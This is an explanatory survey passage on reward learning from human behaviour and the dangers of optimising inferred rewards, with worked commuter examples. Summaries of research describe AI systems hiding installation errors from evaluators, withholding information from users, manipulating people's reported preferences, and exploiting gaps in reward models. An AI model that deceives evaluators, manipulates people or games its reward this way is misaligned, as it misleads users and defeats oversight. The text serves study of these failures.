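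A test with a small language model gave a similar result. The task was to solve arithmetic problems with five tools, and each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. Kim and colleagues' reward model preferred the correct solution to one with at most one error in 70% of cases on average, compared with 32% for the maximum entropy method. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would have scored 50% on this test.

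In the grid experiment, a reward function that is the same everywhere would score a perfect zero even though it gives the AI no guidance. Kim and colleagues deal with this problem by choosing, from the functions that remain, the one that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be bad. This adds another assumption about who is doing well.

The method also depends on the declared limits. A limit that is too tight makes the AI discard the true reward, while one that is too loose excludes hardly anything. Kim and colleagues admit that these limits may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results, which requires an independent way to tell good results from bad. The method also assumes that all the demonstrators want the same thing. If one commuter hates changing trains and another only wants to save time, the AI will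 look for a single reward function that fits them both.

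## What must the AI know about what the human sees and can do?

Assuming a limit on people's mistakes doesn't stop an AI from inferring the wrong values if it is wrong about what they could have done. Suppose a new express bus gets the commuter to work in 30 minutes. She cares only about travel time, but she hasn't heard of the bus, so she keeps taking the faster train service, which is worth −46 to her. An AI that has read the bus timetable calculates that she loses 16 minutes every morning. If the designer specified that she never loses more than 5, the AI rejects her true reward function and keeps one in which she dislikes buses.

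An AI that uses the Boltzmann model makes the same mistake. Suppose it starts with two equally likely candidates. In one, she cares only about minutes. In the other, she also dislikes a bus ride as much as 20 extra minutes, so the bus is worth −50 to her. She takes the faster service five mornings in a row, and the AI assumes β = 0.1.

| Options the AI thinks she chose from | Belief that she dislikes buses | Average value of the bus | What the AI books |
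|---|---|---|---|
| Faster service, direct train | 50% | −40 | Bus |
| Faster service, direct train, bus | 99.5% | −49.9 | Faster service |

With the correct list of options, the AI learns nothing about buses from her behaviour, but it still books one because −40 is better than −46. The AI that adds the bus to the list keeps her on the train, which leaves her worse off than if it had never watched her.

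The error is in the observation model, the AI's assumption about what the human sees, believes and can choose. The human model can still be correct, because she may choose exactly as the Boltzmann formula predicts. Her action shows what she prefers only relative to the options she knew about and the information she had. The denominator of the Boltzmann formula is a sum over options, and the AI has to decide which options to include before it can learn anything.

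### Actions, information and long-term plans

In a 2017 essay on misspecified models in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans describe how an AI can be wrong about a person's actions, information and long-term plans.

If the AI wrongly believes that somebody could have taken an action, it may infer that they were determined to avoid it. The AI also has to work out what the person did. This is easy when a car records the driver's steering and braking, but much harder from a video of two pilots, where one may nudge the controls or nod to the other. Suppose somebody attacks one of the pilots and he hits back by reflex. If the software that labels the video counts the blow as an action, the IRL algorithm will treat it as a choice that reveals his values. Whether it should depends on what happened in his mind, and the algorithm can't learn that from a video.

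People act on what they know. If somebody walks to a café that has already closed, an AI that assumes they knew it was closed may infer that they enjoy walking. Somebody who takes an ineffective drug may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill or may want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. People also forget things, and an AI that doesn't account for this might conclude that somebody who often resets their passwords likes doing so.

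Long-term plans are hard to infer from short records. Internet services hold short records of many different people but rarely follow one person for years, and most services record only online activity. A log may show that a student reads course notes and Wikipedia most days, but not that she passes the exam and gets an internship because of this reading.

Even a complete record may not be enough to infer a person's values. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day, but if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to the goal and misses two days, it scores 98%. An algorithm that picks the model with the most accurate predictions then infers the wrong values.

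One could argue that more detailed data would favour the correct model, because somebody studying for an exam studies differently from somebody reading for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but not reassuring. They point out that in language modelling, programs that treated text as a simple chain of words predicted the next word better than programs built on grammar, although one would expect the opposite from linguistic theory. They suggest giving extra weight to predictions closely tied to the reward, such as what the person does on day 100.

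### Which wrong options do the most harm

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies errors about options in more detail. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye, and she doesn't notice a cheaper pack that contains more. If a robot assumes she compared the two, it infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

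If a person does something the robot thought impossible, the robot can detect that its assumptions are wrong and fall back on a safe behaviour. It doesn't notice the other errors, which Freedman and colleagues sort into five classes. In the A classes, the person could choose the best of all the options that she has or the robot thinks she has. In the B classes, she can't choose that option, but the robot thinks she can.

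| Class | Could the person choose the best option? | Error in the robot's list | Average regret | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Omits options she had | 0.04 | not given |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options she didn't have | −0.04 | not given |
| A3 | Yes | Both | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| B2 | No | Adds options she didn't have | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| B3 | No | Both | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The figures come from simulations on four 20 × 20 grids with a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person chose the best route from her list of routes, and the robot inferred how much she minded lava and extra steps. The robot then planned its own route using the average inferred reward. Regret is the true reward lost compared with a robot that knew her real options. It is negative when a wrong assumption happens to help.

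The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors didn't lead to a worse route. The average for B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret. With 24 cases and a standard deviation of 6.4, that average has a standard error of about 1.3, so the highest regret is more informative than the average.

A variation on the commuter's journey shows what goes wrong in B3. Suppose engineering works close both of her usual lines, so she can only take the 90-minute train or walk for three hours. She takes the train. An AI that doesn't know about the closures thinks she turned down two much faster trains. If its list of her options includes the walk, as in B2, the AI can see that she avoided the longest journey. If the list leaves out the walk, as in B3, she seems to have picked the slowest option, and the AI concludes that she wants long journeys. By the same reasoning, one robot in the simulations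 inferred that a person was trying to walk as far as possible through as much lava as possible.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that errors can cancel out. Their theorem assumes that the person would make the same choice from her real options as from the robot's list, and that any pair of lists is as likely as the same pair swapped. Swapping the lists turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one, so the expected regret is zero. A1 and A2 mirror each other in this way. In A2, the robot thinks the person rejected options she never had, but she would have rejected them anyway, so its inference is correct. The theorem doesn't cover the commuter's bus, because she would have taken it if she had known about it.

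Freedman and colleagues chose most of the lists at random, which they admit isn't realistic. In one further test, the simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, as a real person might if a square were called "the goal". The robot assumed she had also considered a route that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal. She crossed some lava to reach the goal, and the robot inferred a very inaccurate reward function, with a regret of 0.67.

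They recommend that designers err on the side of a long list, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This is sensible protection against the worst errors, but it would also put the bus on the commuter's list, a B2 error. They also suggest that the robot check its list with the person when a choice looks strange. In the commuter's case, the robot would only need to ask whether she knows about the bus.

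### False beliefs about how the world works

A person may know all her options and be wrong about where they lead. For example, a driver who skids on an icy road didn't want to skid, but may have misjudged how the car would respond. In *Where Do You Think You’re Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine try to infer such beliefs from behaviour. They use the same kind of planning equation as Chan and colleagues, in which the value of an action depends on the rewards R and on the probability T of reaching each next state. Standard IRL takes T from the real world and adjusts R until the person's actions look nearly optimal. Reddy and colleagues first watch the person in tasks where they know R, and adjust T to fit her actions. The resulting T describes where she believes her actions lead, and they use it to infer her rewards in new tasks.

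Observing a person in one known task isn't enough to infer what they believe their actions do, because any behaviour in it would fit a belief that every action leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, or assume that the person expects only outcomes that some available action could really produce.

In grid simulations by Reddy and colleagues, a standard algorithm failed to learn the rewards of simulated people with false beliefs, but it succeeded when given estimates of those beliefs. Inferring rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues connect this with Mindermann and Armstrong's proof that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they plan.

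They also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and their actions best fitted a slower version of the game. Reddy and colleagues then added software that inferred where each player expected to go and fired the engines that would actually take them there. The players' rate of successful landings rose significantly, and their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

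The software clearly helped the players, but the experiment is weaker evidence that it had correctly inferred their beliefs. Somebody who understands the physics but reacts slowly might also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people know how the world works but plan with a simplified version of it. They tested reward inference only on simulated people.

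Economists have the same difficulty, and Rawat and Rust show its size by counting unknowns. In a problem with 10 states and 3 actions, 20 independent probabilities describe a person's behaviour. By their formula, it takes 321 numbers to specify the rewards, beliefs and discount factor behind it. Many combinations of these numbers therefore fit the same behaviour, so an economist has to fix some of them in advance.

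The usual way to do this is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. Suppose the commuter, who cares only about travel time, wrongly believes that she will miss the connection every other day. She expects the faster service to take 55 minutes on average, so she boards the 50-minute direct train. An AI that knows the real average is 46 minutes, and assumes she expects the same, infers that she dislikes changing trains.

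If the rewards are known, an economist can infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers estimated what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of their serve affects their chances of winning. The researchers could do this because the reward is obvious (1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it) and because they restricted the form the beliefs could take.

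Some newer methods avoid specifying the human's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read serialised fiction and decide after each episode whether to continue. Nobody knows how to specify what these readers expect from the next episode, so the algorithm uses the episodes that actually followed. This makes the calculation possible but still assumes that readers' expectations were right on average.

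### Evaluators who see only part of the result

In all these cases, the AI learns from evidence it has not influenced. But an AI that acts can change what people see, and therefore what they tell it about their values.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers fit a reward function to people's comparisons. Evaluators rarely see everything an AI did. A chatbot may read web pages that its user never opens, and a programming assistant may run commands in the background. Lang and colleagues assume that an evaluator forms a belief about what happened and compares the results on that basis:

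P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β(E[G | o] − E[G | o′])),

where o and o′ are what the evaluator sees of two attempts, E[G | o] is the return the evaluator expects after seeing o, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Standard RLHF treats these comparisons as if the evaluator had seen everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, if each attempt always looks the same to the evaluator, an AI trained in this way on unlimited comparisons maximises how good its work looks.

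Their main example is an AI that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose an evaluator who sees an ordinary log without errors thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked. The AI can also produce a long log that proves the installation worked, but this wastes the user's time.

| What happened | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installation worked, ordinary log | 10 | 6.8 |
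| Installation worked, long log | 9 | 9 |
| Installation failed, error shown | −5 | −5 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −6 | 6.8 |

The AI learns the right-hand column. When the installation fails, it hides the error, which makes the result look 12.8 points better than it is. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. When the installation works, it produces the long log and loses 1 point of true value to make a better impression, which they call overjustification. They prove that if an AI trained this way falls short of the best policy, it must be doing at least one of the two. They also cite other researchers' experiments in which language models learned to deceive evaluators who had limited time or information.

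An evaluator who knew exactly how the AI behaves would allow for the hidden errors, and the problem would disappear, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. A more practical approach is to give the learning algorithm a model of what the evaluator believes, which improved results in their small experiments. Some ambiguity can still remain. Suppose the comparisons show that an ordinary log is worth 6.8. The evaluator might value a clean run at 10 and one with hidden errors at −6, since 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−6) = 6.8. But values of 7 and 6 also give 6.8, so the evaluator might hardly mind hidden errors. The remaining ambiguity vanishes in some settings but is large enough in others to allow arbitrarily high regret.

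### When hiding information helps

The AI in that example hides errors because it learned the wrong reward, but an AI that maximises the human's true reward can also have reasons to hide things. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) extends CIRL to the case where the human and the assistant each see only part of the world. In the paper, the assistant interferes with the human's observations if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human strictly more information. The paper identifies three reasons for an assistant to do this.

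The AI may know something that it can't say directly. Suppose it can delete trains from the departures list on the commuter's phone but can't send her messages. It learns that the next train is too full to board, so it deletes that train. The list now contains less information about departures, but she knows not to wait for a train she can't board. Emmons and colleagues prove that an AI may need to remove information in this way even if the human plays optimally. This seems to contradict a standard theorem that extra information never hurts a rational decision-maker. They resolve the conflict by judging interference by the AI's whole policy instead of by a single deletion. If the AI always deletes full trains, the commuter learns more from the edited list than she would from an untouched one. There is always an optimal pair of policies for the human and the AI that involves no interference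 in this broader sense.

The AI may also hide information to find out what the person wants. Suppose it will book the commuter's tickets from tomorrow and thinks there is a 50% chance that she counts a change of trains as 10 extra minutes and a 50% chance that she doesn't mind changing. Without more evidence, it would book the direct train, which is worth −50, over the faster service, which is worth −51 on average. Today the direct train is 20 minutes late. If she knows this, she will take the faster service whatever her preference, and the AI learns nothing. If the AI hides the delay, she takes the direct train only if she dislikes changing. She then loses the equivalent of 14 minutes, so the expected loss from hiding the delay is 7 minutes. Knowing her preference saves 4 minutes a day if she doesn't mind changing, or 2 on average, so the expected saving exceeds the expected loss after four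 bookings.

Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant has this reason only if the person makes the best immediate choice. The reason disappears if the person plays optimally or can tell the assistant her preferences. In the example, the assistant could ask her whether she minds changing trains.

Lastly, the assistant may hide information because the person makes mistakes. Suppose the direct train beats a local bus by 10 minutes on clear days and by 70 on days with roadworks, and half of all days have roadworks. The train is always better, so a perfectly rational commuter doesn't need the traffic report. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.1 and sees the report, she takes the bus on 27% of clear days. Without the report, she compares the train with the average bus journey, which is 40 minutes worse, and takes the bus on only 2% of days. Hiding the report reduces her average loss from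 1.4 minutes a day to 0.7.

However, if her choices come from the hidden reasons that economists assume, which look just like mistakes to the AI, hiding the report loses her about 1.4 minutes a day instead of saving her 0.7.

Interference need not give people false beliefs. Emmons and colleagues show that somebody who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, which means that events she considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Interference makes her less certain but doesn't mislead her, so Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". Somebody who takes her screen at face value can be misled, like the commuter who trusts the departures list and believes that the direct train is on time.

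### When the AI influences what people report

Asking the commuter what she wants avoids some of these problems, but an AI may be able to influence her answer. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) give an example in which a person is equally likely to prefer each of three actions, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The AI can manipulate the person before she reports her preference, or leave her alone, in which case she reports it accurately. The AI then chooses one of the three actions.

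Carey and Everitt consider two models of how manipulation changes the number a person reports. In the first, it raises the number by one, with 2 becoming 0. In the second, it shifts the number in the other direction. (Their text describes the person in the second model as always truthful, but the policy they give for her makes sense only with this shift.) An AI that knows which model is true can manipulate the person, undo the shift and still find the right action.

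| What the AI does | Value if manipulation raises the number | Value if manipulation lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone and follows her report | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Manipulates her and subtracts one | more than 2/3 | −2/3 |
| Manipulates her and adds one | −2/3 | more than 2/3 |

In CIRL, the AI maximises expected reward, so its behaviour depends on its prior over the two models. If the AI is wrong about which model is true, the person would have been better off switching it off, which is worth 0. The AI can't detect the error from her report, because all three answers are equally likely under both models.

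Carey and Everitt say that the AI will manipulate her if it thinks one model is even slightly more probable than the other. Their figures suggest that it has to be more confident than that, since following an honest report is worth 2/3 in either case. If successful manipulation were worth 1, for example, the AI would choose it only if it were more than 80% sure of the model. The main danger here is therefore an overconfident AI. Leaving her alone is the only one of the three policies that works when the AI doesn't know how manipulation would affect her.

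### The observation assumptions

To infer values correctly from what people do and say, an AI needs the following assumptions to hold, or some other way to make up for them:

- The AI knows which options the person could take and had noticed. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, an AI that was wrong about this sometimes inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.
- It can tell deliberate actions from reflexes and accidents, which Steinhardt and Evans's pilot shows it can't learn from video alone.
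- It knows what the person knew when she chose. Otherwise a trip to a closed café looks like a love of walking.
- Its data cover enough of the person's plans to show what the steps were for, and its model is accurate enough to use them. The person who works for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100 shows the need for both.
- It knows what the person believes her actions will lead to, or has seen her in tasks with known rewards. Reddy and colleagues needed such tasks, and Rawat and Rust's count shows why behaviour alone isn't enough.
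- People who judge its work see everything that matters to them, or the AI knows what they believe about the rest. Lang and colleagues prove that it otherwise learns to look good, and that knowing these beliefs doesn't always remove the ambiguity.
- The person knows how the AI selects what she sees. Emmons and colleagues' result on calibrated beliefs depends on this.
- The AI knows how its own behaviour affects what people report, or leaves their reports alone. In Carey and Everitt's example, a wrong guess about this makes the AI worse than useless.

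## Does harder optimisation of an inferred reward make outcomes worse?

An AI that is wrong about what the commuter knew or could do will infer the wrong reward. How much this harms her depends on how hard the AI then optimises that reward. An AI that only chooses between her two usual trains can waste a few minutes of her day, but one that searches every flat, job and timetable in the country has far more ways to act on the same mistake.

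Three separate effects can make a stronger search worse for her:

- Selection: the AI picks the option with the highest estimate, which tends to be one it has overestimated.
- Leaving the data: the search reaches situations that her behaviour never covered, so nothing has corrected the inferred reward there.
- Omission: the AI gives up things that the inferred reward leaves out to get more of the things it counts.

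### Picking the option that looks best

Suppose the AI is looking for a new flat for the commuter. The true values of the flats, in minutes a day, vary around zero with a standard deviation of 10. The AI's estimate for each flat is off by a random error, also with a standard deviation of 10, and both are normally distributed. The AI picks the flat with the highest estimate. The table shows the average result.

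| Flats compared | Raw estimate for the chosen flat | Its true value | Correct Bayesian average | Average that assumes errors half as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 17.4 |
| 100 | 35.5 | 17.7 | 17.7 | 28.4 |
| 1,000 | 45.8 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 36.7 |

The more flats the AI compares, the more it overestimates the winner, because a very high estimate usually includes an upward error. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. But the winner also gets better as the search widens, so in this example harder optimisation leads to disappointment but not to a worse outcome.

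A correct Bayesian average removes the overestimate. Here, the true values vary as much as the errors do, so on average half of any high estimate is luck, and the AI should halve it. The method works in general because a flat's Bayesian average is its expected true value, given everything the AI has observed. The AI chooses by comparing these averages, so its choice adds no new information about the flat. The chosen flat's expected true value therefore equals its average, and looking at more flats can't lower it.

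This fails if the AI's assumptions are wrong. The last column shows an AI that believes its errors have a standard deviation of 5, so it keeps 80% of each estimate when it should keep half. It still picks the right flat, but it may be wrong about whether she should move at all. If moving is as bad for her as losing 20 minutes a day, the AI expects the best of 100 flats to leave her 8.4 minutes better off, but she ends up 2.3 minutes worse off.

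A wider search does more damage if the AI's errors are larger for some options than for others and the AI doesn't allow for this. Suppose staying put is worth 0 minutes and every flat in an unfamiliar town is worth −30, but the AI's estimates for these flats have errors with a standard deviation of 15. If the AI takes its estimates at face value and looks at one flat, the chance that it seems better than staying is 2%. With 10 flats, the chance that at least one seems better is 21%, and with 100 it is 90%. Her expected loss rises from 0.7 minutes to 6 and then 27. An AI that knew what flats in this town are usually worth would leave her where she is, however many flats it looked at.

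In IRL, the AI gets this protection by optimising the average of the candidate rewards, as Ramachandran and Amir proposed. But the average is correct only if the prior, the human model and the observation model are all correct. An algorithm that picks the single best-fitting reward function lacks this protection.

### Leaving the data

A designer can test an inferred reward on data similar to what the AI learned from. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a reward that does well on this test is safe to optimise. They use the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a learned reward has low error on the data but the best policy for it has high regret.

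Lukas Fluri sets out the definition in his own summary of the paper. Let D be the data distribution, which says how often each combination of state and action appears in the training data. The average error of a learned reward R̂ is

E_D[ |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| ] / range(R),

where R is the true reward and range(R) is the difference between its highest and lowest values. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. D is safe for an error ε and a regret L if every learned reward with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with a regret below L.

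The positive result is that any D which covers every state and action is safe for some ε above zero. Fluri and his co-authors also show how small ε has to be. It is enough that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × range(J)/range(R) × min D(s, a) × L,

where γ is the discount factor, range(J) is the difference in expected return between the best and worst policies, and min D(s, a) is the frequency of the rarest combination in the data. The bound can't be improved by more than a factor of √2. Even in the most favourable environment, the first two terms multiply to about 0.7. If the rarest combination makes up one millionth of the data and the designer wants a regret below 0.1, the average error has to be below 0.00000007. Realistic tasks have so many states and actions that some combinations must be at least this rare.

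The negative result assumes that the designer accepts a fixed average error, say 1%. The data distribution D is then unsafe if there is a bad policy whose states and actions together make up less than 1% of the data. A learned reward can be exactly right everywhere else but give everything this policy does the highest possible score, or slightly more. The average error stays within 1%, but the bad policy is the best one under the learned reward.

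Fluri illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Its reward model is trained on many harmful answers and scores them badly, but hardly any of them replace every space with a cat emoji. The reward model could score answers in that style highly without visibly affecting its test results, and a chatbot trained on it could learn to give such answers. If there are at least 100 such styles, each bad and unlike the others, no choice of training data is safe at an error of 1%, because at least one style must make up 1% of the data or less.

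Developers often try to prevent this with regularisation, which penalises moving away from a reference policy such as the language model they started with. If the data cover everything, a small enough error then guarantees a better result than the reference policy, unless that policy is already the best one under the penalty. But for any fixed error and penalty, the mismatch can still occur if the worst policy is rare enough in the data. Fluri's summary reports a similar theorem for RLHF, where the usual penalty is the KL divergence from the reference model. A policy that always gives an answer the reference model gives with probability q incurs a penalty proportional to log(1/q). If q falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, this penalty only doubles, but the reward's error on that answer can grow a thousandfold without raising the average error.

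These are worst-case results, because one bad reward function is enough to make D unsafe, even if no real training method would find it. Fluri calls them "weak evidence" that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. There is also experimental evidence that the problem occurs in practice. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues used rewards learned alongside one agent to train new agents from scratch, and some of the new agents failed. A reward can look good because the first agent never reached the situations where the reward was wrong. How badly the new agents failed seemed to depend on the design of the reward model and on the data.

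### What the inferred reward leaves out

A learned reward may also omit something valuable, even if everything it includes is correct. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, using a recommendation system as an example. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. The example represents users' limited attention by capping the sum of the squares of these four numbers at 100. The designers can't easily measure diversity or well-being, so the system optimises only ad revenue and engagement quality.

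Suppose it starts with a lot of diversity and well-being:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Best for the designers | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy fully optimised | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system trades away diversity and well-being that the designers can spare. Later it trades away more than it gains.

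Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be much larger than this. In their model, the true value depends on several attributes of the world and rises with each of them. A constraint limits what is possible, and lowering any attribute always leaves room to raise another. The proxy rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. Their theorem says that, whatever level of true value somebody names, full optimisation of the proxy ends at or below that level if two conditions hold:

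- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any given level. (Formally, the set of possible states with a true value of at least u is compact for every u.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition holds, for example, if each attribute brings diminishing benefits relative to the resources it uses, and both benefits and resource use add up across attributes. The commuter may think a shorter journey is worth losing ten minutes of sleep, but not five hours. The second condition explains why the AI's power matters. An AI that also controls her working hours can take much more of her sleep than one that can only choose her train.

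Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that their recommendation example meets the conditions, but it doesn't quite meet them when the constraint uses squares. A negative amount of well-being uses up as much attention as an equal positive amount, so the system gains nothing by pushing well-being below zero, and the loss stops growing at the last row of the table.

The theorem covers any incomplete proxy, whether a person wrote it or an algorithm inferred it. IRL can produce an incomplete proxy if the designer leaves an attribute off the list of features, or if the person has never had to give anything up for an attribute. For example, the commuter has never had to choose between a faster train and clean drinking water, so her behaviour doesn't show how much clean water matters to her.

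### Why the true reward rises before it falls

Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall geometrically. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of each frequency multiplied by its reward. This makes each policy a point, each reward function a direction, and the set of all possible policies a solid shape with flat sides. Optimising a reward means moving as far as possible in its direction without leaving the shape.

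The angle between the proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree. Like the STARC distance, it ignores differences that don't affect how policies rank, so an angle of zero means identical rankings. If the angle is below 90 degrees, moving in the direction of the proxy also increases the true reward at first. When the policy reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and follow that side. The proxy still rises in the new direction, but the true reward may fall.

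In a simplified version, the AI can work for the commuter for up to an hour each day, spending x hours on her travel and y hours on her diary. Her true reward is x + 3y and the inferred reward is 3x + y. The angle between the reward vectors (1, 3) and (3, 1) is 53 degrees.

| Point | x | y | Inferred reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The AI reaches the one-hour limit | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
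| Inferred reward fully optimised | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Until the AI runs out of time, it does more work on both her diary and her travel, and she benefits from both. After that, it can do more on her travel only by doing less on her diary, which she cares about more. If her true reward were 3x + 2y, the angle would be only 15 degrees and her reward would keep rising to the end.

To find out how often harder optimisation lowers the true reward, Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one in different proportions. They increased optimisation pressure by making the AI's choices less and less random, using the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy formulas that IRL uses to model humans. The true reward fell at some point in 19.3% of the experiments. In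 the rest, it could still end well below the best possible value.

Their early-stopping rule prevents the fall if the designer knows an upper limit θ on the angle. At each step, the AI divides the gain in the proxy by the distance the policy moves. It stops when this ratio drops below sin(θ) times the length of the proxy's direction, because beyond that point some reward function within θ of the proxy could be falling. In the example, the length is 3.16, so a θ of 53 degrees gives a threshold of 2.53. The ratio drops from 3.16 to 1.41 at the one-hour limit, so the AI stops there and she keeps her 1.5.

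In the experiments the rule prevented every fall, but it reduced the reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the environment. Because the rule has to stop early enough for every reward function within the limit, it also stops when the true reward would have kept rising. If her true reward were 3x + 2y and the designer had still set θ at 53 degrees, the AI would have stopped at 2.75 when it could have reached 3. If θ is too small, the rule may give no protection.

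Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the learning method and the amount of data, or from expert judgements of the true reward. Neither is easy for values inferred from behaviour. Under Skalse and Abate's results on changed environments, the inferred reward can be the opposite of the true one, and under the rule, the AI does not start optimising if θ is 90 degrees or more.

### When a means looks like an end

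A small angle doesn't always mean a small loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an AI that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste, the AI should cook vegetables more often, but if she dislikes vegetables and eats them to stay healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

Their main example has three states, which could be a student's ordinary days, a day of revision and the day of passing an exam. Ordinary days are worth 0, revision −1 and passing a large number, say 100. After each exit from an exam, there is a 1% chance per day that the next one comes up. The student can always keep revising instead of taking the exam. Suppose the AI has seen the student revise and mistakenly gives revision itself a value of 5.

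| Policy | True reward per day | Inferred reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Revise for a day, then take the exam | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Revise for ever | −1 | 5 |

The AI keeps the student revising forever, which is the worst possible policy, even though the inferred reward differs from the true one only in the value of revision. The angle between the two rewards, measured over the share of time spent in each state, is about 3 degrees. The student can revise every day but can pass an exam only about once in a hundred days, so a small error in the value of revision outweighs a correct value for passing exams.

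Marklund and colleagues define this mistake as a mixture,

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V*,

where r is the true reward of a state, V* is the value of being in it when future rewards are included, and β is the degree of confusion. They prove that, however small β is, the best policy for r̂ is the worst one for r if the end is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again. The proof covers only this example. They expect the same problem elsewhere if the most rewarding states can't be visited often, while a low-reward state that leads to them can.

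Marklund and colleagues also show how an AI could make the mistake. In a common form of reward learning, people compare short clips of behaviour, and the algorithm assumes that they judge each clip by the total reward within it. But people also care about what will happen next. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give a grid example in which people would prefer a clip of a robot walking towards a treasure to one of it walking away, even if it reaches the treasure in neither. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the algorithm learns V* instead of r. They connect this with an agent trained on a learned reward for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung.

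IRL is less exposed to this error because it models people as planning ahead. If its model includes the exam, an IRL algorithm can explain the revision without giving it any value. If the model leaves out the exam, or the fact that revision helps, the AI may still infer that the student likes revising, as in Steinhardt and Evans's example of the 99 boring days. Potential shaping also rewards intermediate steps, but those rewards cancel out, whereas the student's AI collects the reward for revision every day.

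### Measurements on learned rewards

To measure the rise and fall without knowing a person's true reward, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a "gold-standard" reward model stand in for the human. It labelled the data, they trained proxy models on the labels, and they optimised language models against the proxies. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured optimisation pressure by the KL divergence between the original and the optimised model. As it grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve follows

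R(d) = d (α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). If the formula continued to hold, the whole gain would be gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Adding a KL penalty during training didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given distance.

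Later work found the pattern in other settings. Some methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used school mathematics problems, where anyone can check the answer. With several reward models, accuracy under best-of-n sampling rose and then fell as n grew. Accuracy is stronger evidence than a gold score because it doesn't depend on a second model being right.

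The most recent measurements concern how far the data allow a developer to go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat training as a selection problem much like the search for a flat. The true values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the AI knows them only through M comparisons. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

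σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Some choice of comparisons and proxy achieves a constant fraction of this. Beyond K ≈ log(pM), more optimisation brings no further gain because the data contain no more information about which answers are best. More data help only slowly. If the gain grows with √log M, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by about 25%.

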